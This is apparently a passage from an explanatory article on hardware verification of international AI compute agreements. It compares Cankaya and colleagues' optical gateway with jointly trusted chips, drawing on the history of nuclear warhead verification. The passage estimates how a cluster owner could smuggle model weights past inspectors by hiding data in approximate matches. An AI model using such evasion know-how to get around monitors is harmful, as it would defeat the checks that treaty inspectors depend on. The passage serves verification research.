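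If inspectors accepted approximate matches, the owner could hide data in the small differences. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this leak at about 0.1 bits per token, the unit of text a model produces. A cluster of 200,000 AI chips, each generating 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faked hardware failures would leak only about one kilobit a day. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system that limits the leak by measuring how well a permitted computation predicts each output.

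By April 2026, Cankaya and colleagues had simulated their gateway in software but had not tested it in hardware. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. The gateway also depends on guards and sensors to stop data from leaving by radio or through the power lines. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* would tolerate leaks of a few kilobits a second and estimates that the equipment would add less than 1 percent to the cluster's cost. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because B's computers handle A's secrets there and even a few leaked bits could matter.

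### The record from nuclear arms control

Much of Cankaya's evidence against jointly trusted chips comes from attempts to verify nuclear warheads. Inspectors can identify a warhead by its radiation, but a full measurement would reveal secrets about its design. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to solve this with information barriers, which process the measurements internally and display only "pass" or "fail". For this to work, the host must be sure that the device leaks nothing and the inspector must be sure that the host has not rigged it.

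Kütt and Glaser (2019) write in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that after thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a viable system that satisfied both sides. They attribute this to a lack of trust in the electronics. Cankaya also quotes the statement that there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system, and links it to *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, by Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues.

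Some nuclear researchers responded by removing the electronics. Kemp and colleagues propose a method that protects the warhead's secrets without relying on electronics or software, according to the abstract quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. One reason for avoiding electronics, which Philippe and d'Errico (2020) give in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, is that someone can manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor. This reason applies equally to verification chips.

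This history supports Cankaya's use of optical parts, but it is less informative about a small, open chip. The older information barriers that Kütt and Glaser compare used commercial processors or programmable chips, often with secret schematics. One American system needed five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. A joint British and Norwegian project published its software and circuit diagrams but still relied on a commercial microcontroller. None of these projects gave both sides a processor they could trace from source to silicon.

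Kütt and Glaser also think that a simple enough processor could work. They built an information barrier from an Apple IIe computer, whose 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors. It clearly distinguished a reference object from a slightly different one in 150 measurements of each, and each measurement took two to three minutes. The test used small laboratory radiation sources, not warheads.

The argument for using the 6502 depends partly on its age, since nobody in the 1970s had reason to sabotage a future warhead inspection. A new verification chip would lack that advantage and would also be much larger. MLEM, the small demonstration chip from ETH Zurich, has the equivalent of about 400,000 transistors in its standard cells, nearly a hundred times as many as the 6502.

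### Which tasks suit each approach

Some researchers support a shared chip even though hardware is difficult to inspect. Petrie and colleagues argue that an open, auditable design could earn the trust of all parties. Ilhan and colleagues conclude that no single check is enough, but that several layers of checks could support cooperation even between rivals. But Cankaya and colleagues cite the same survey as a reason to avoid jointly trusted processors.

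What the device can do depends on where it is installed. A gateway monitors only the data entering and leaving a data centre, so it makes the results of forbidden work harder to get out but cannot stop the work itself. A chip beside each AI chip can monitor the work directly and, if the agreement allows, block it. This chip can also stay with the AI chip when the owner moves the AI chip to another building.

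Cankaya's design should be much faster to deploy. It uses parts that companies already sell and is meant to be deployed in weeks or months. *Technical Options* estimates that AI chips with built-in verification hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in advanced AI development. Adding separate devices to existing chips would be quicker, but the states would still have to design, make and inspect the devices.

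| Task | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording traffic at a data centre's boundary | Each state's own hardware with optical splitters | The owner can recompute every hash |
| Repeating AI calculations | Each state's own computers in a sealed room | The work needs far more computing power than a small chip has |
| Counting operations beside each AI chip | Paired chips from the shared RTL | The work is simple, and both chips must give the same count |
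| Enforcing a limit on future use | Three voting chips, or one inspected chip | One state should not be able to halt the AI chip by making its own chip disagree |

A small inspected chip could also be useful inside Cankaya's system. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* says that the logic for recording traffic can be simple enough to inspect physically. *A system overview* describes another candidate, TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" checks an untrusted processor's work before releasing its output. The sentry repeats the arithmetic but leaves most of the complicated scheduling to the processor. Its prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for two states to review together. TrustGuard relies on everyone trusting one sentry, but two rivals could each build one from the shared RTL and require both sentries to approve every output.
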